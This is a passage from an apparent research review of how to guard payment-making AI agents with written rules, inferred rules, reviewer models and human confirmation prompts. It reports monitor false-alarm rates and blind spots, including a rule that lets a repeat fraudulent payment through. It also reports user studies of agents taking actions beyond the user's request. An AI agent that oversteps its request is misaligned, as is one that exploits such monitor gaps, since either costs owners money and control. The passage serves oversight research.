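AgentDojo contains no approvals, so no risky action could satisfy the rules. The monitor flagged every tool call whose name matched a risky type, just as a simple keyword list would have. On banking tasks, where moving money is often the job, it flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. The 29.3% figure therefore mostly shows what happens when the record lacks a fact that a rule depends on, and is little evidence about formal rules in general. The researchers recommend using these rules to choose runs for human review, not to block actions. They didn't rerun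 the tasks, so the 29.3% counts alarms rather than spoiled work.

Checking payment recipients against the account's earlier records reduced the monitor's false alarms. The rule about money, used alone, flagged 11 of 25 harmless banking runs. When the researchers limited it to payments to recipients missing from those records, it flagged 6. Across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the change removed 75 false alarms. It also lowered the share of successful banking attacks the rule caught, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

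If the five general rules performed at the firm as they did on AgentDojo, they would produce about 2,900 alarms a day, of which 7 would be real.

### Unusual payments and normal mistakes

Detectors that learn from past behaviour look for departures from it. They may flag a correct insurance premium of 4,900 because it is paid only once a year. They can also miss a monthly payment of 200 for software that the firm cancelled in March, because it looks exactly like the payments of the previous two years.

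A detector can also learn from the records that a violation is normal. Suppose Harlow has always sent each invoice by both email and post, and the firm has always paid both copies. A miner would learn that payments to Harlow come in equal pairs, and might raise an alarm in the first month that an agent correctly pays once. The rule about known recipients has a similar weakness, because once a fraudulent payment has gone through, its recipient is in the account's history and a second payment to that recipient would pass.

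A firm might ask a second language model to review the agent's work. If the agent makes a mistake in 1 task out of 100 and the reviewer misses 1 in 10 of those mistakes, 1 task in 1,000 ends with an uncaught mistake. But if whatever misled the agent also misleads the reviewer, the reviewer misses most of the mistakes and the rate stays close to 1 in 100.

Tests by Wu and Gong provide some indirect evidence that models share errors. Each of five models carried out between 54 and 59 of the same 60 forbidden actions, so any two of them both failed on at least 48. These models were taking actions rather than judging them, but a reviewer without the hidden facts would probably have failed too. Giving the reviewer access to other records should therefore help more than choosing a different model.

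The agent's confidence doesn't reliably warn of unsafe changes either. In the simulation by Zheng and colleagues, models rated their confidence in each proposed change, and 87% of the proposals fell in the top tenth of the scale. For models that always proposed an action, 41.7% of the changes would have been unsafe if carried out directly. Confidence barely distinguished safe proposals from unsafe ones because the models could not see the facts that made a change unsafe.

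### The case for writing intent down

Wang, Görz and colleagues (2025) argue for stated intent in *Anota* by contrasting two kinds of software fault. A program that reads or writes memory it shouldn't is always wrong, so a tool can detect this without knowing what the program is for. Whether a user may delete another user's file depends on what the developers wanted, so somebody has to tell the tool. The firm's problems divide in much the same way, since a lost update makes the books wrong at any firm, but whether a second payment of 2,500 is wrong depends on the firm.

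Anota lets developers state their intent in short annotations inside a Python program. An annotation might restrict the program to reading files from a single folder, or forbid it from writing a password to a log. A monitor reports any action that breaks an annotation, and a fuzzer runs the program on many generated inputs to find ones that cause such an action.

The researchers tested this on 35 flaws in four deliberately vulnerable applications. The fuzzer found all 35 with annotations and none without them, even when the researchers supplied the exact inputs that trigger the flaws. This is good evidence for their argument, because the faulty behaviour occurred both times, but the fuzzer had no way to recognize it as a fault without annotations.

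They then examined 60 popular Python projects, skipping any they couldn't understand within an hour. They found 22 previously unknown flaws, 17 of which received CVE identifiers, the standard catalogue numbers for security flaws. Writing the annotations took about an hour per application.

The accuracy of an annotation depends on what its author knows about the program. Anota raised a false alarm when one program wrote a login token to a log, because the annotator didn't know that the program had already cancelled the token. In a separate study, 11 people annotated six applications they had never seen, and their annotations exposed the target flaw in 55 of 66 attempts. Seven of the 11 failures involved one application where the annotator had to work out which function should require authorization. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer who already knew which function it was could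 simply fix the code.

So a written rule seems most useful when its author knows the rule but can't check every place where it applies. The firm's owner is often in this position. She knows that no invoice should be paid twice, but she can't watch every payment.

None of these experiments involved agents or payments, and none compared annotations with rules mined from normal use. They show that stated intent can help a fuzzer detect faults it would otherwise miss, but they don't show that mined rules would have missed the same faults.

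### The case for inferring it

People who favour inference can accept Anota's results and still argue that most rules will never be written. Anota's participants found it more practical to forbid particular bad actions than to list everything the program was allowed to do, but a list of forbidden actions leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that even a precise, executable set of rules can contain a wrong rule or lack an exception. All five hazards that Zheng and colleagues left out of their declared conditions got past the guard.

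Developers do write some rules for their agents. *ActPlane* (2026) examined the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and classified 64% of their 2,116 statements as policies. The share ranged from 0% in one project to 97% in another. The study included only projects that had such a file, so it can't show how many developers write nothing.

Writing a rule doesn't ensure that software enforces it, either. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), developers can get their policies into software that applies them reliably, while end users' policies usually remain ordinary text that the model is trusted to follow. If the firm's owner types her 32,000 floor into an agent's instructions, she has stated her intent, but the payment tool may still have no check for it.

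Inference requires less of her and can also find conditions that nobody thought to mention. For example, MINES inferred that an order must have the status "paid" before it can be refunded.

The two sides disagree mainly about where the missing rules are. A program can infer only rules that have left traces in schemas or records. Writing down the firm's three rules is clearly better than inferring them, since it takes a few minutes and a mistake could cost thousands. Inference makes more sense for the many small conditions she would never get round to listing, such as that a refund must go to the customer who placed the order.

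### Asking a person to confirm

As a compromise, software can propose rules and a person can approve them. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model drafts rules from tool specifications, which describe what each tool can do; records of harmless tasks, which show where rules are too strict; and observed attacks, which show which conditions are missing. A formal check confirms that the new rules preserve security requirements set in advance, and administrators then review the rules before deployment.

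The formal check can't establish that those requirements are what the firm wants, so the quality of the rules depends heavily on the reviewers. If half of 100 proposed rules were wrong, reviewers with the error rates that Staats and colleagues found for program invariants would accept 13 to 30 of the wrong ones and reject 5 to 16 of the right ones. That is better than deploying all 100, but the firm would still enforce many bad rules.

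The other compromise is to ask a question just before the commit. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a version of this with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. A second relied on a model that reviewed each action. The third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

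The third group blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act. They then approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

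Since each person set four rules, the group had 35 members. Together they faced 245 excessive actions and blocked about 40%. The reported differences imply that people who judged every action blocked about 60%. Asking people about each action therefore helped, but they still allowed many excessive ones. Yan compared complete designs, so the experiment doesn't explain why standing rules lowered the share blocked.

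It is also unclear how many of the 133 approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as excessive if it fell outside the original request, but a user can reasonably decide she wants an extra action once the agent proposes it. Her approval would then be a new statement of intent. Participants may also have been less careful in a simulation than they would be with their own money or files.

A more specific question might work better. Yan's prompts described the proposed action without recommending an answer. The firm's software could give the owner a reason to check by adding the fact that caused the doubt: "You paid Harlow Paper 2,500 at 09:10. Is this for a different invoice?" Direct evidence that such questions work is hard to find. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found policies generated or rewritten during execution in four research papers but in no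 production system.

A rough calculation shows when questions are worth their cost. Suppose each real violation would lose 2,500 and the owner stops 40% of those she is asked about. With 109 questions a day, 9 of them about real violations, each question saves an average of

$$\frac{9}{109} \times 0.40 \times 2{,}500 \approx 83.$$

This is probably worth a minute of her time, even though eleven of every twelve questions are unnecessary. If she were asked about each of the 2,900 alarms a day from the five general rules, each question would save only about 2.40, and she would soon stop reading the questions. A detector that is too inaccurate to block payments automatically can therefore still be accurate enough to trigger a question.

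The owner's answers could also become written rules, which would mean fewer questions later. This requires care, because her answer may apply only to one payment. Yan cites an earlier system, Janus, that turned single decisions into broader rules. When its developers tested it with simulated users, some rules that suited one case didn't fit a later one.

If the software prompts the owner only when a detector flags a payment, it also misses whatever the detector misses. The 3,000 payment from Reserve looks ordinary, so no detector would flag it. The owner would have a chance to mention her tax bill only if the software prompted her to choose an account for every payment, or at least for every payment from Reserve.
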